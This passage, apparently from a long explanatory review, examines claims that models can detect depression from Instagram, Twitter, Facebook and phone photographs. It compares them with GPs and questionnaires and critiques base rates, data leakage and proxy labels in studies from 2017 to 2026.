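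Finally, no doctor saw any of the 166 participants for the study. The doctors in the meta-analysis judged whether a patient was depressed at the time, drawing on a consultation and sometimes years of acquaintance. The model had photographs from several years and a single label for all of them. Even identical percentages would not show that the model could replace a doctor.

### What the researchers said in defence

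Reece and Danforth call the comparison an "informal benchmark" in the main text and acknowledge in a footnote that comparing such figures "is not a statistically robust means of model comparison". But they leave this caveat out of the abstract, where they claim that the models outperformed GPs. The footnote also omits the base rate, which distorts the precision figures more than any lack of statistical robustness does.

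Reece was clearer when he spoke to KQED, a year before most of the headlines. "You can't even really compare the two in a formal sense," he said. According to the station, his reasons were that primary care doctors see the general population rather than just Instagram users, and don't sort patients into two categories as the program does.

The pair's better argument is about access. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* notes that many countries lack or underfund mental health services, and that the method needs only a person's consent to share their posting history. Whether a doctor would do better does not matter for someone who never sees one. Danforth suggested in the University of Vermont release that a warning "could help you get to a doctor sooner".

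A shortage of clinicians is a good reason to develop a screening tool, but it also makes false alarms harder to handle. At a base rate of 4%, the All-data model would flag 529 of every 1,000 people, and someone would have to assess all of them to find the 28 who are depressed. People who can share an Instagram account can also fill in the PHQ-9 online, so screening by photograph would need to reach people who would not answer the questionnaire's nine questions, or add information that the answers don't provide.

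A test can help a doctor even if it is less accurate than the doctor. If the All-data model's errors were unrelated to the GP's, a positive label would raise the chance that a GP's depression diagnosis was correct from 42% to 49%, and a negative label would lower it to about 31%. With the Pre-diagnosis model, the chance would be 58% after a positive label and 37% after a negative one. These changes are modest, and nobody has tested the assumption that the models' errors are unrelated to the GP's. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who studies social media and was not involved in the research, told KQED that the goal was to give clinicians tools that add to what they already use.

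### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would compare the model and the doctor on the same people, using the same reference standard. If the tool is for general practice, researchers should recruit consecutive patients, whatever they came for. Each GP would hold an ordinary consultation and then record whether they thought the patient was depressed. The patient would also fill in the PHQ-9, since any practice could use that instead of the model.

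Within a few days, a trained interviewer would carry out a semi-structured interview without knowing the GP's opinion, the questionnaire score or the model's output, because knowing any of these could bias the interviewer's judgement towards it. In *Capturing omega sign in the clinical assessment of depression by deep learning*, a study of a facial expression associated with depression, the researcher who labelled the expression and rated symptoms knew who had a diagnosis. The study treats the model's high validation accuracy as a sign that this caused little bias. But a model trained on biased labels can learn the bias and then score highly when tested against labels that share it.

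Before the trial, the researchers would have to finish the model using photographs from people outside the trial. They would also have to set the model's cut-off, the period the photographs should cover, and the rule for turning them into one answer per patient. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results would favour the model, since the doctors can't revise their diagnoses.

The comparison should also include patients for whom the model has no answer. In the 2017 study, 43% of the people who began a survey refused to share their Instagram data. If the same share of depressed patients refused, a model with a sensitivity of 70% would find only 40% of the depressed patients in the practice, fewer than the GPs do. The model would also have no answer for patients who had no account or had posted nothing for months.

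The main results would be each method's sensitivity and specificity, with a comparison of their answers for each patient. Testing both methods on the same patients removes differences between samples, the chief weakness of the 2017 comparison. Measuring a sensitivity of 50% to within five percentage points would take about 384 depressed patients, or roughly 1,750 patients in total at a base rate of 21.9%. Comparing the GP alone with the GP using the model's output would also show whether the photographs add anything to the GP's diagnosis.

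Parts of this design already exist. *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* analysed 581 people in Germany, 72% of whom joined through GP practices. A structured interview, the SCID-5, identified 90 of the 581 as depressed. The researchers compared their models with the PHQ-9 questionnaire in the same people, but not with the GPs' own judgement, and the models used questionnaires, body measurements and blood tests rather than photographs. Recording the GP's opinion and asking participants for photographs would bring a study like this close to a fair test.

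### The nearest existing comparisons

No published study appears to have tested both clinicians and a model reading social-media photographs on the same people. Two studies from 2026 come close in different ways.

Zhu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, compared a camera-based system with a questionnaire in 98 outpatients at a hospital in Shenzhen, three quarters of them aged 12 to 18. The system analysed tiny head and neck movements in about a minute of video. The system's sensitivity for depression was 95.9%, compared with 83.6% for the questionnaire. Psychiatrists' interviews were the reference standard, so the study could not test whether the system was better than a clinician.

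The system's specificity was 4.0%. Its sensitivity and specificity fit a sample of 73 depressed patients and 25 others, in which it labelled 70 of the 73 and 24 of the 25 as depressed. Youden's index is then almost zero. Of the 94 patients it labelled depressed, 74.5% were depressed, the same share as in the whole sample. At this cut-off the system provided no useful information about who was depressed, despite a sensitivity far above that of GPs or the Instagram model. At least one author was affiliated with the company that developed the system.

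The other study did test clinicians and models on the same material. The Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* reports that 108 clinicians and ten language models assessed three simulated psychiatric interviews, one each on depression, mania and schizophrenia. They rated 100 features of each patient's mental state. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, rated about 72% of the features correctly on average, and the clinicians about 68%.

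The models did well using only transcripts, whereas the clinicians could watch the recordings. But most of the clinicians were early in their careers, and the task was to rate individual symptoms rather than diagnose depression. The study used no photographs, and its three simulated patients, only one of them depressed, were too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity for depression.

Direct comparisons are also scarce in research on cognitive impairment. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a review of 71 studies, found only eight that compared a model with physicians. The models generally matched or exceeded the physicians. One neural network had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, compared with 47% and 91% for a group of two family doctors, a neurologist and a geriatrician. The eight studies differed widely in their patients and physicians,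 but results like these are a reason to run the same kind of test for depression, with a newer model than the nine-feature one from 2017.

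## Studies of volunteers and patients with measured symptoms

Since 2017, several research groups have tested whether models can predict depression from social-media posts or phone photographs. They identified depression with a symptom questionnaire or a clinician's diagnosis, and tested each model on people whose data was not used to train it. Predictions from images alone were usually only slightly better than chance, although one small study of Brazilian students had a much better result. Later studies only partly replicated the 2017 findings about colour and faces, and several of those findings also appear in people who are lonely or have a different illness. The models date from 2018 to 2024, so the results do not show what current vision-language models could do.

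### Predicting questionnaire scores from images

Guntuku and colleagues had 887 American Twitter users fill in the Beck Depression Inventory. They analysed 145,436 images from the 560 users who had posted at least 20. They tried to predict each person's score from features averaged over that person's images, rather than sort people into depressed and not depressed. They divided the users into ten groups and predicted the scores in each group with a model trained on the other nine.

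The predicted scores had a correlation of at most 0.167 with the real ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

0.167² = 0.028

The images accounted for about 3% of the differences between people's depression scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model would put two randomly chosen users in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With 560 people, the correlation's margin of error is about 0.08 either way, so this small correlation is probably real.

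It was also the best of 12 results, and came from a model that combined every type of feature and also learned to predict age and gender. Models that used only colour gave correlations of 0.07 and 0.11. The model with the 0.07 correlation had larger errors, on average, than giving everyone the average score.

In the same study, Guntuku and colleagues estimated depression in a larger group of Twitter users who had not taken the survey. They based the estimates on the words of the users' tweets, using a program trained on Facebook posts. Images predicted these estimates far better than they predicted questionnaire scores. The correlation was about 0.45 for colours alone and 0.62 for all the features together, which accounted for 38% of the variation in the estimates.

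The gap is more likely due to the difference between the two targets, text-based estimates and questionnaire scores, than to the size of the groups. Among the surveyed users, the text-based estimates had a correlation of only 0.12 with Beck scores. A person's words and pictures both depend on their age, interests and habits, so pictures can predict a score calculated from words without revealing much about depression. A larger group also gives a model more to learn from, which could explain part of the gap, but when Guntuku and colleagues trained a model on the larger group and applied it to the surveyed users, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.164 with their questionnaire scores.

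Guntuku and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that researchers can use text-based estimates when they have no questionnaires. Models trained on those estimates did about as well on the surveyed users as models trained on questionnaire scores. This supports using the estimates to train a model, but both kinds of model made weak predictions.

In *See and Read*, Mann, Paes and Matsushima (2019) had more success with Instagram. They surveyed students at a Brazilian university, 221 of whom shared their Instagram data. They counted students as depressed if they scored 20 or more on the Beck inventory, which indicates moderate or severe symptoms. Of the 221 students, 132 (59.7%) met this threshold. Mann and colleagues suggest that students who felt depressed may have been more willing to take part.

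The researchers used posts from the 60, 212 or 365 days before the survey and averaged the predictions for each student's posts to get one score per student. They trained the models on 60% of the students, tuned them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. The table shows the best model of each type. The specificity and Youden's index are approximate because they were calculated from the published precision and recall.

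| Model's input | Precision | Sensitivity (recall) | Specificity | F1 score | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Captions | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Photographs and captions | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| None: every student "depressed" | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Mann and colleagues concluded that combining photographs and captions worked best, because it gave the highest F1 score. But the combined model labelled about 80% of the students as depressed, and its F1 score was only slightly higher than the score from labelling every student as depressed. The model that used only photographs had an F1 score below that baseline, but it separated depressed students from the others better than either of the other models did.

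If its results are taken at face value, the photograph model also did slightly better than unaided GPs, whose Youden's index is 0.31. At the 21.9% rate of depression among the GPs' patients, the model's positive predictive value would be 39%, close to the GPs' 42%, and it would identify 67% of depressed people, compared with their 50%. This is the strongest result for images alone in any of these studies.

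This result probably overstates what the model could do in general practice. More than a third of the Brazilian students had severe symptoms, which are probably easier to detect, and the reference standard was a questionnaire, not an interview. The result also comes from the best of 12 image classifiers, and choosing a classifier after testing exaggerates its accuracy. With 132 students in one group and 89 in the other, the sensitivity and specificity each have a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points.

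Even so, the gap between this study and the Twitter study is large, and chance may not explain all of it. Instagram users may reveal more about themselves in their pictures than Twitter users do. Mann and colleagues also used a stronger neural network and adjusted part of it for this task. Other researchers had trained that network on 940 million public Instagram images. Guntuku and colleagues used a fixed set of features from an older network.

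### Followers' comments and patients' records

The 2017 model used the numbers of likes and comments as well as the photographs. In *Exploring the Utility of Community-Generated Social Media Content for Detecting Depression* (2018), Ricard, Marsch and colleagues analysed the text of followers' comments. They recruited Instagram users through a website for paid tasks and kept the 749 who had complete data and at least 25 posts, mostly in English. The participants filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The researchers counted a score of 15 or more as depression, and 69 people (9.2%) reached it.

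The researchers trained their models on 671 people and tested them on the other 78. The models used the emotional tone of captions and comments, along with counts such as the number of likes, but no features of the images. Followers' comments gave an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the users' own captions.

This might mean friends' replies reveal something that the user's own words do not. But only eight of the 78 people in the test were depressed, so the AUC for comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.92. The study is too small to show that comments predict depression better than captions.

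*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) used clinicians' diagnoses from medical records. The researchers obtained the Facebook archives of 74 patients with mood disorders (62 with major depression and 12 with bipolar disorder), 79 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and 70 healthy volunteers. They had screened the healthy volunteers with a structured interview or a questionnaire.

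For patients, the researchers used only posts from the 18 months before each person's first psychiatric hospital admission. This reduced the chance that a model would detect the effects of medication or being in hospital. They averaged each person's data, divided the people into five groups for training and testing, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

Birnbaum and colleagues' model distinguished patients with mood disorders from healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.77. It used 40 measurements of each image, mostly of colour, and the words of private Facebook messages, which people probably write less guardedly than public posts. They did not report a score for images alone, so the result does not show how much the images contributed. The task was also easy, since the patients were about to enter hospital and the volunteers had no significant symptoms.

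### Faces photographed automatically

People choose which photographs to publish. In *MoodCapture*, Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024) removed that choice by having a phone take the pictures. They recruited 181 Americans whom clinicians had diagnosed with major depression in a structured interview, the SCID, and 177 of them agreed to share photographs.

For 90 days, an app prompted the participants to complete the PHQ-8 three times a day. It took up to five pictures with the phone's front camera as they answered the question about feeling down, depressed or hopeless. They had agreed to be photographed but did not know exactly when it would happen.

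Everyone in the study had depression, so the model predicted whether a person's symptoms were above or below a cut-off when the phone took the picture, rather than who was ill. The study measured mood repeatedly, which Reece and Danforth had not done. The unit of analysis was the image, and 110,272 images remained after exclusions. About 67% of them were taken when the person scored above the cut-off. The researchers split the data so that all of a participant's images stayed in the same part.

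A random forest that used the three-dimensional positions of points on the face had a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.50. The model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.14. A model that predicted the symptom score itself had an average error only 6% smaller than that of a model that used just the person's age, gender and time taken to answer the questions.

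The university's publicity gave a very different impression. Dartmouth's *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024) reported that the app "correctly identified early symptoms of depression with 75% accuracy". Labelling every image "depressed" would have been right 67% of the time. And a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 could not have reached 75% on these images. Its sensitivity and specificity must add up to 1.2, so even if it caught every depressed image, its specificity would be 0.2 and its accuracy would be:

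0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.74

The 75% must therefore describe a different model or measure. The phrase "early symptoms" is also misleading, since every participant already had a diagnosis. The paper's two scores are slightly inconsistent, because at this base rate a balanced accuracy of 0.60 implies a Matthews coefficient of about 0.18 or more.

Nepal and colleagues describe a 2015 attempt in which researchers collected 5,811 front-camera photographs from 37 students and found too little information in them to predict depression. They attribute their own better result partly to improved cameras. *FacePsy* (2024) notes that Nepal's team did not release its app, data or analysis code, so other researchers may find the result hard to check. *FacePsy* describes another phone system, which collects facial data during ordinary phone use instead of during a questionnaire.

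### The results on one scale

The AUC makes these results easier to compare. When a model gives only a yes-or-no label, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which may be slightly lower than the AUC of the underlying score. The figure for Guntuku and colleagues is the share of pairs of people their model would rank correctly if scores follow a bell curve.

| Study | Model's input | Tested on | Measure of depression | AUC or equivalent |
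|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guntuku and colleagues | Images | 560 people | Beck score | 0.55 |
| Reece and Danforth | Images, likes and comment counts | User-days from 166 people | Reported diagnosis and CES-D | 0.59 |
| Nepal and colleagues | Positions of points on the face | Images of 177 people | PHQ-8 at that moment | 0.60 |
| Mann and colleagues | Images | 221 people | Beck score of 20 or more | 0.69 |
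| Ricard and colleagues | Followers' comments, no images | 78 people | PHQ-8 score of 15 or more | 0.71 |
| Birnbaum and colleagues | Images and private messages | 144 people | Medical records | 0.77 |

On the same scale, unaided GPs score about 0.66 and the PHQ-9 about 0.85, both measured against interviews. The two highest figures in the table come from models that used words. The 2017 figure may be too high because of data leakage, which the other studies avoided.

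### Whether the 2017 markers recur

Several of these studies measured the same features as the 2017 study, but none repeated its procedure with new participants, so none is a direct replication. Another study, of a different illness, measured colour in much the same way as Reece and Danforth but did not build a predictive model.

*Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Hänsel, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared 34 clinician-diagnosed patients with 34 healthy volunteers of similar age, sex and race. The researchers averaged the features of each person's Instagram posts (11,947 in total), so very active users did not count more than others.

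The patients' photographs had fewer faces, 1.5 per photograph compared with 2.4 (p < 0.001). They were also less saturated, by an average of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.033). They were darker by an average of 0.027 on the same scale, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.073), and neither was the difference in hue. The differences in saturation and brightness are more than twice as large as those in the 2017 study, but still too small to notice in a single photograph.

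Hänsel and colleagues compared 22 image features. With that many comparisons, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the groups did not differ. The difference in faces is large enough to be convincing despite this, but the difference in saturation is not.

The table compares the 2017 findings with the later results.

| 2017 finding | Guntuku and colleagues, surveyed users | Mann and colleagues, students | Birnbaum and colleagues, mood disorders | Hänsel and colleagues, schizophrenia spectrum |
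|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluer | Not significant | Not reported | Yes | Not significant |
| Less saturated | Not significant | Opposite | No difference reported | Yes |
| Darker | Not significant | Not reported | No difference reported | Not significant |
| Fewer faces per photograph | Not significant (profile pictures) | Number varied more | Not measured | Yes |

In the larger group of Twitter users, whose depression Guntuku and colleagues had estimated from text, the images of users with higher estimates were greyer and darker, matching the 2017 pattern. Among the surveyed users, no image feature was significantly associated with depression after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Small effects remain possible, because 560 people may be too few to detect them.

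Among the students, higher saturation was one of the two strongest signs of a high Beck score in a model that used only simple visual features, which contradicts the 2017 result. The other sign was greater variation in the number of faces per photograph. Mann and colleagues suggest that high-scoring students usually posted selfies or landscapes and only occasionally a picture with a group of friends. This is only weak evidence against the idea that depressed people post greyer pictures, because they inferred both signs from the weights in one model and did not test their significance. The hashtags of the students with severe symptoms were not gloomy either, and included "love", "smile" and "summer".

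The finding on blue has the best clinical support. Birnbaum and colleagues found more blue and less yellow in the photographs of patients with mood disorders than in those of healthy volunteers, and they averaged hue correctly, as an angle. They used photographs from before the patients' first hospital admission. In the 2017 study, the depressed participants' photographs were also bluer than the controls', but only before diagnosis.

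However, the Facebook study has the same weakness as the 2017 pre-diagnosis comparison. The patients' photographs stopped at their hospital admission, while the volunteers' continued until they joined the study, so the patients' photographs were probably older on average. Birnbaum and colleagues also found that both groups of patients posted smaller images than the healthy volunteers. Older or cheaper phones would explain this more easily than mood would, and the researchers acknowledge they could not rule out differences in cameras.

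The 2020 Facebook study found less yellow in the photographs, but a later paper by Hänsel and colleagues says it found bluer and "more yellow" photographs. Birnbaum worked on both papers.

### Loneliness, other illnesses, age and gender

A feature can be more common in depressed people without being specific to depression. In *Exploration of the Relationships Among Narcissism, Life Satisfaction, and Loneliness*, Kim, Nan and Kim (2021) analysed 25,394 Instagram photographs from 179 South Korean students. They measured loneliness with a questionnaire but did not measure depression.

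Lonelier students posted photographs with fewer faces (a correlation of −0.18), and the faces looked less happy (−0.19). Their photographs also had a smaller share of reds, oranges and yellows (−0.22), and so a larger share of greens, blues and violets. All three correlations are stronger than the 0.167 that Guntuku and colleagues achieved for depression with every image feature combined, but theirs was a harder test, on people the model had not been trained on.

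Depression and loneliness often occur together, so some of the lonely students may also have been depressed. The study did not measure both, so it cannot show which one affects the photographs. But it does show that a model that treats few faces and cool colours as signs of depression could mislabel someone who is only lonely. Students who were more narcissistic or more satisfied with their lives posted photographs with more faces. Together with the results for schizophrenia, this suggests that the number of faces mainly reflects a person's social life. Age may also matter, because Hänsel and colleagues found that older participants posted fewer faces.

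Posting greyscale images is not specific to depression. In the larger Twitter group, the proportion of greyscale images had a correlation of 0.30 with estimated depression and 0.26 with estimated anxiety. Only users with higher estimated depression had darker images. They also smiled less in their profile pictures, while users with higher estimated anxiety smiled slightly more. These differences could be more specific signs of depression, but they depend on estimates from text that had little relation to questionnaire scores.

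Age and gender had effects of similar size. The next table gives the correlations from the same Twitter group, with those for depression adjusted for age and gender.

| Feature | Being a woman | Being older | Estimated depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 0.16 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
| Saturation | −0.17 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Brightness | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

Women posted greyer and darker images than men, and younger people posted greyer images than older people. If a study's depressed group is younger than its control group, or has a larger share of women, it will tend to post greyer photographs even if depression has no effect. Reece and Danforth recorded gender only for the controls, so a gender difference could partly explain their findings on greyness and darkness. In the Facebook study, the patients with mood disorders were about three years younger than the healthy volunteers,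 but the share of women was almost the same in both groups.

The content of photographs may be more informative than their colour. In *A Picture May Be Worth a Thousand Lives*, Badian, Ophir and colleagues (2023) studied 841 Facebook users who had posted 177,220 images and answered a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Ninety-two of the users (10.9%) were at high risk. The researchers used CLIP, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to score each picture against 24 descriptions, such as "bright photo" and "photo of sad people". They averaged each person's scores and entered the averages into a logistic regression.

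This simple model predicted high suicide risk from images alone, and did it better than standard image-recognition networks. People at risk posted images with more negative emotion and fewer signs of belonging. These differences are easier to interpret than a difference in average hue, and clinicians can check them. But suicide risk is not the same as depression, and fewer signs of belonging could equally indicate loneliness.

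Researchers need to compare depressed people with patients who have other conditions, not just with healthy volunteers, to find out whether any visual feature is specific to depression. Birnbaum and colleagues compared patients with mood disorders to patients with schizophrenia and related disorders. Their model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.72 using only the words of private messages, and the AUC fell to 0.70 when they added images. They suspect they had too few participants for so many features, so a larger study might find that images help.

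## Studies that label people by what they post

Systems that combine text and images often reach F1 scores above 0.9 when they identify depressed users of Twitter and Reddit. These scores are far better than the results for people with measured symptoms, but researchers labelled the users from their posts without assessing them for depression. A system can therefore score well by recognising people who write about depression. In most tests that allow a comparison, photographs added little to the text.

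### Building a dataset without a diagnosis

*Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) notes that large sets of social-media data with clinical diagnoses are not readily available. Recruiting patients is slow, and their data is sensitive. A program can instead search millions of public posts for people who announce a diagnosis, then download everything else they wrote. In *SMHD*, Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) used text patterns, rather than hand labeling, to find people who reported any of nine mental health conditions, and matched them with control users.

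Shen and colleagues built a popular Twitter dataset this way in 2017. Marvi, Keikha and Nadi (2026) explain in *Vis-Dict* that users counted as depressed if they had posted one of a few phrases, such as "I've been diagnosed depression", and as normal if they had never posted anything containing the letters "depress". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) report in *Detecting and Measuring Depression on Social Media Using a Machine Learning Approach* that the dataset had 1,402 depressed users and that Shen's system was right 85% of the time. The system's image features described only the profile picture, so we can learn little from this result about posted photographs.

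Researchers can also label people by judging their posts. Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media*, searched Twitter for users whose profiles contained terms from a list of 1,500 that suggest depression. Three judges from a university psychology department then decided whether each user showed depressive symptoms. The final dataset had 3,981 users labeled as depressed and 4,789 controls who expressed no symptoms in their tweets. The judges agreed fairly well, but because they did not interview the users, this shows only that they interpreted the tweets similarly.

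Anshul, Pranav and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media*, combined the two methods. They collected tweets from May 2021 to January 2022 and found 760 users who announced a diagnosis, along with their posts from the month around the announcement. For controls, they picked users at random, checked a month of each person's tweets by hand, excluded anyone who showed signs such as hopelessness or negative talk, and used 760 of the rest.

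### One system, step by step

Marvi and colleagues' system takes a user's posts and produces a single label. It works as follows:

1. **Text.** XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on many languages, splits a post into fragments of words and converts them into a list of 768 numbers. Posts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
2. **Image.** The program shrinks the picture until its longest side is 224 pixels and fills out the square with the picture's average colour. CLIP, the network that matches images with phrases, divides the square into patches and converts them into another 768 numbers.
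3. **Missing images.** About 90% of the posts have no picture, so the program estimates what CLIP's numbers might have been. It uses a "visual dictionary" that gives each common word the average numbers of the training images posted with it. For a post without a picture, it combines the entries for the post's words, giving more weight to distinctive ones.
4. **Combination.** The program shortens the text and image lists to 512 numbers each and joins them into one list of 1,024.
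5. **Sequence.** It takes up to 512 of the user's posts in order, shortens each list to 256 numbers and adds numbers that mark the post's position. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then adjusts each post's numbers using those of the other posts. During training it learns which posts to give more weight.
6. **Output.** The program averages the adjusted lists and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. It labels the user depressed if the score is above 0.5.

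Marvi and colleagues first trained the text and image networks on single posts, giving each post the same label as its author. A cheerful tweet from a "depressed" user therefore counted as depressed, just as a cheerful day did in the 2017 Instagram study. Marvi's team then trained the transformer on whole timelines.

To limit leakage, the researchers deleted the tweet in which each user announced the diagnosis, paired each depressed user with a control who had the same number of tweets, and kept all of each person's posts in the same data split. On 352 test users, half of them labelled depressed, the system had an F1 score of 0.945 and an AUC of 0.989.

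The order of the posts contributed almost nothing to this result. Without the position numbers, the F1 score was 0.942, although a version that estimated missing images with a neural network lost more than four percentage points. Bucur, Cosma and colleagues (2023), in *It's Just a Matter of Time*, obtained similar results with another transformer. On Twitter data, a version that used the time between posts scored 0.931, and one that took posts at random and ignored their order scored 0.927. On Reddit, the version that ignored order scored higher, at 0.902 compared with 0.869. These systems seem to rely mostly on what a person generally posts, and much less on how those posts change as an illness develops.

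### What the images add

The table shows F1 scores with and without images, and the score from labelling everyone depressed.

| Study and data | Without images | Images only | With images | Everyone "depressed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdavar and colleagues, Twitter | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Bucur and colleagues, Twitter | 0.86 | Not tested | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Bucur and colleagues, Reddit | 0.84 | Not tested | 0.84 | 0.55 |
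| Anshul and colleagues, Covid-era Twitter | 0.83 | Not tested | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Marvi and colleagues, all posts | 0.94 | Not tested | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Marvi and colleagues, posts with pictures | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Comparisons are useful only within each row, because even the studies that started from Shen's dataset used different selections from it. Bucur and colleagues had 1,402 depressed users, Marvi and colleagues had 1,752, and Anshul and colleagues, who also tested their system on Shen's dataset, had 2,522.

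The rows for Bucur and colleagues compare a text-only transformer with the most similar transformer that also used images. Adding images raised the score by about two points on Twitter but did not raise it on Reddit, where the average depressed user had about 4,700 text posts and only 33 image posts. Sampling posts at random instead of in consecutive blocks raised the Twitter score by four points, about twice as much as adding images did.

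In Marvi and colleagues' study, adding images improved results across all posts by about one percentage point. Repeated training runs of the same system varied by about as much, so this gain could be due to chance. Images were more informative in posts that had real pictures, where the image-only F1 score was 0.86, by far the strongest result for pictures in these studies.

Some of that score may come from text inside the images. Bucur and colleagues point out that images in such datasets include memes and screenshots, and that CLIP can encode text in a picture. A screenshot of a quotation about despair counts as an image, but detecting it has little to do with colour, faces or photography. Marvi and colleagues did not test pictures with and without text separately. Their image-only AUC is also the same to four decimal places for whole users and for single tweets, so one of the two figures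 is probably a copying error.

Their paper lists even higher "image-only" scores, up to 0.92, for versions that fill in the missing images. Those versions estimate most of the images from the posts' text, so the scores are not evidence about photographs.

Anshul and colleagues report the largest gain from images, nine percentage points. In their data 86% of tweets had an image, so images had more opportunity to help. But the gain may also come from leakage of the test data into training. They trained a neural network to predict whether a depressed user had posted each image, then used its output as features for the main classifier. They do not report excluding the test users' images from the network's training data. If those images were included, the features could reflect labels the network had already seen for the test users.

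Yazdavar and colleagues' image-only model used measurements such as colour, sharpness and facial expression. Its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 72%, slightly better than the results from the Brazilian students' photographs. The full model outperformed the text-only models, but this doesn't show that images helped, because the full model also used users' social connections and other features that the text models lacked.

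In this study, the images depressed users posted had an average saturation of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for controls, a gap about ten times the one in the 2017 Instagram study. Age could explain part of this gap. Among users who stated their age, the median was 17 in the depressed group and 19 among controls, and the average saturation of profile pictures rose from about 0.20 for teenagers to 0.39 for people aged 34 to 46.

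Yazdavar and colleagues also concluded that depressed users preferred bluer images, but in their data the images those users posted had less blue on average, at 120 on the 0-to-255 scale compared with 134 for controls. They also reported a link between depression and seeing one's surroundings as grey, though they had not measured anyone's perception.

### Why the scores are so high

Taken at face value, Bucur and colleagues' best Twitter result gives their system a sensitivity and specificity of about 93%, compared with 85% for the PHQ-9. The system probably scores higher because its task is easier, since someone's tweets are unlikely to contain more information about their depression than their answers to questions about their symptoms.

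The labels and the system's predictions are both based on what people post. Under the rules of Shen's dataset, no control has ever written "depress", "depressed" or "depressing". A program that labelled everyone who used any of these words as depressed would have no false alarms. Deleting the announcement of the diagnosis does not solve this, because the same person may mention depression in many other tweets.

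In the text-based studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, accuracy seems to depend heavily on how depression was labelled. Two of the Twitter studies labelled users by symptom questionnaire. Their models classified 71% and 66% of users correctly, while labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been correct for 64% and 61%. A study of the blogging site LiveJournal instead labelled posts by whether they came from a depression community. Its model told the two kinds of community apart with 100% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the depression communities exist to discuss depression. These studies used different methods and are all at least ten years old, but the pattern matches Guntuku and colleagues' finding that images predicted text-based estimates of depression far better than they predicted questionnaire scores.

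People who announce a diagnosis also differ from those who keep it private. In Yazdavar and colleagues' data, 21% of the depressed users stated their age, compared with 5% of the controls. Some people disclose more about themselves, and a program can learn to recognise them. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, a review, notes that people with schizophrenia may hide their diagnosis for fear of stigma. People with depression may do the same, and a system trained on people who are open about their illness could miss them.

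Researchers can screen controls too loosely or too strictly. If they only check that controls have not mentioned a diagnosis, some controls will be depressed. Bucur and colleagues describe a control whose posts showed clear signs of sadness, and their system labelled this person depressed. They counted this as an error but suggest that the system may have been right. Anshul and colleagues avoided such cases by removing any control who seemed hopeless or negative. That also removed people who were grieving, stressed or having a bad month, so their system never had to distinguish these people from depressed ones.

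Errors in the labels should limit how well a true detector of depression can score. Suppose that a fifth of the people who announced a diagnosis had recovered by the time of their posts, and that 4% of the controls were depressed. A program that identified current depression perfectly would then appear to have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%, which gives an AUC of:

(0.80 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.88

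Marvi and colleagues' system reached 0.989. The 20% and 4% are assumptions, but if they are even roughly right, the system must be detecting something besides current depression, such as a habit of writing about mental health or a lasting trait of people who have been depressed.

### Testing the models on patients

The most direct test of these labels used text to predict schizophrenia, rather than images to predict depression. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained three models, each on a group of Twitter users identified by a different proxy for schizophrenia. The first group followed the account of a schizophrenia support organisation. The second had announced a diagnosis. The third consisted of people whose announcements psychiatrists judged genuine after reading them and the ten posts before and after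 each one. The researchers started with 635 people for this group and kept 153.

The researchers trained a fourth model on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed using a structured interview, and on healthy volunteers. They then tested all four models on 20 other patients and nine other healthy volunteers.

| How the researchers labelled people as having schizophrenia | People with this label in training | AUC on people labelled the same way | AUC on the 29 assessed people |
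|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Announced a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Announced a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model that had looked best did worst on patients, identifying only two of the 20, with an AUC far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model trained on announced diagnoses identified 12 of the 20 patients but misclassified seven of the nine healthy people.

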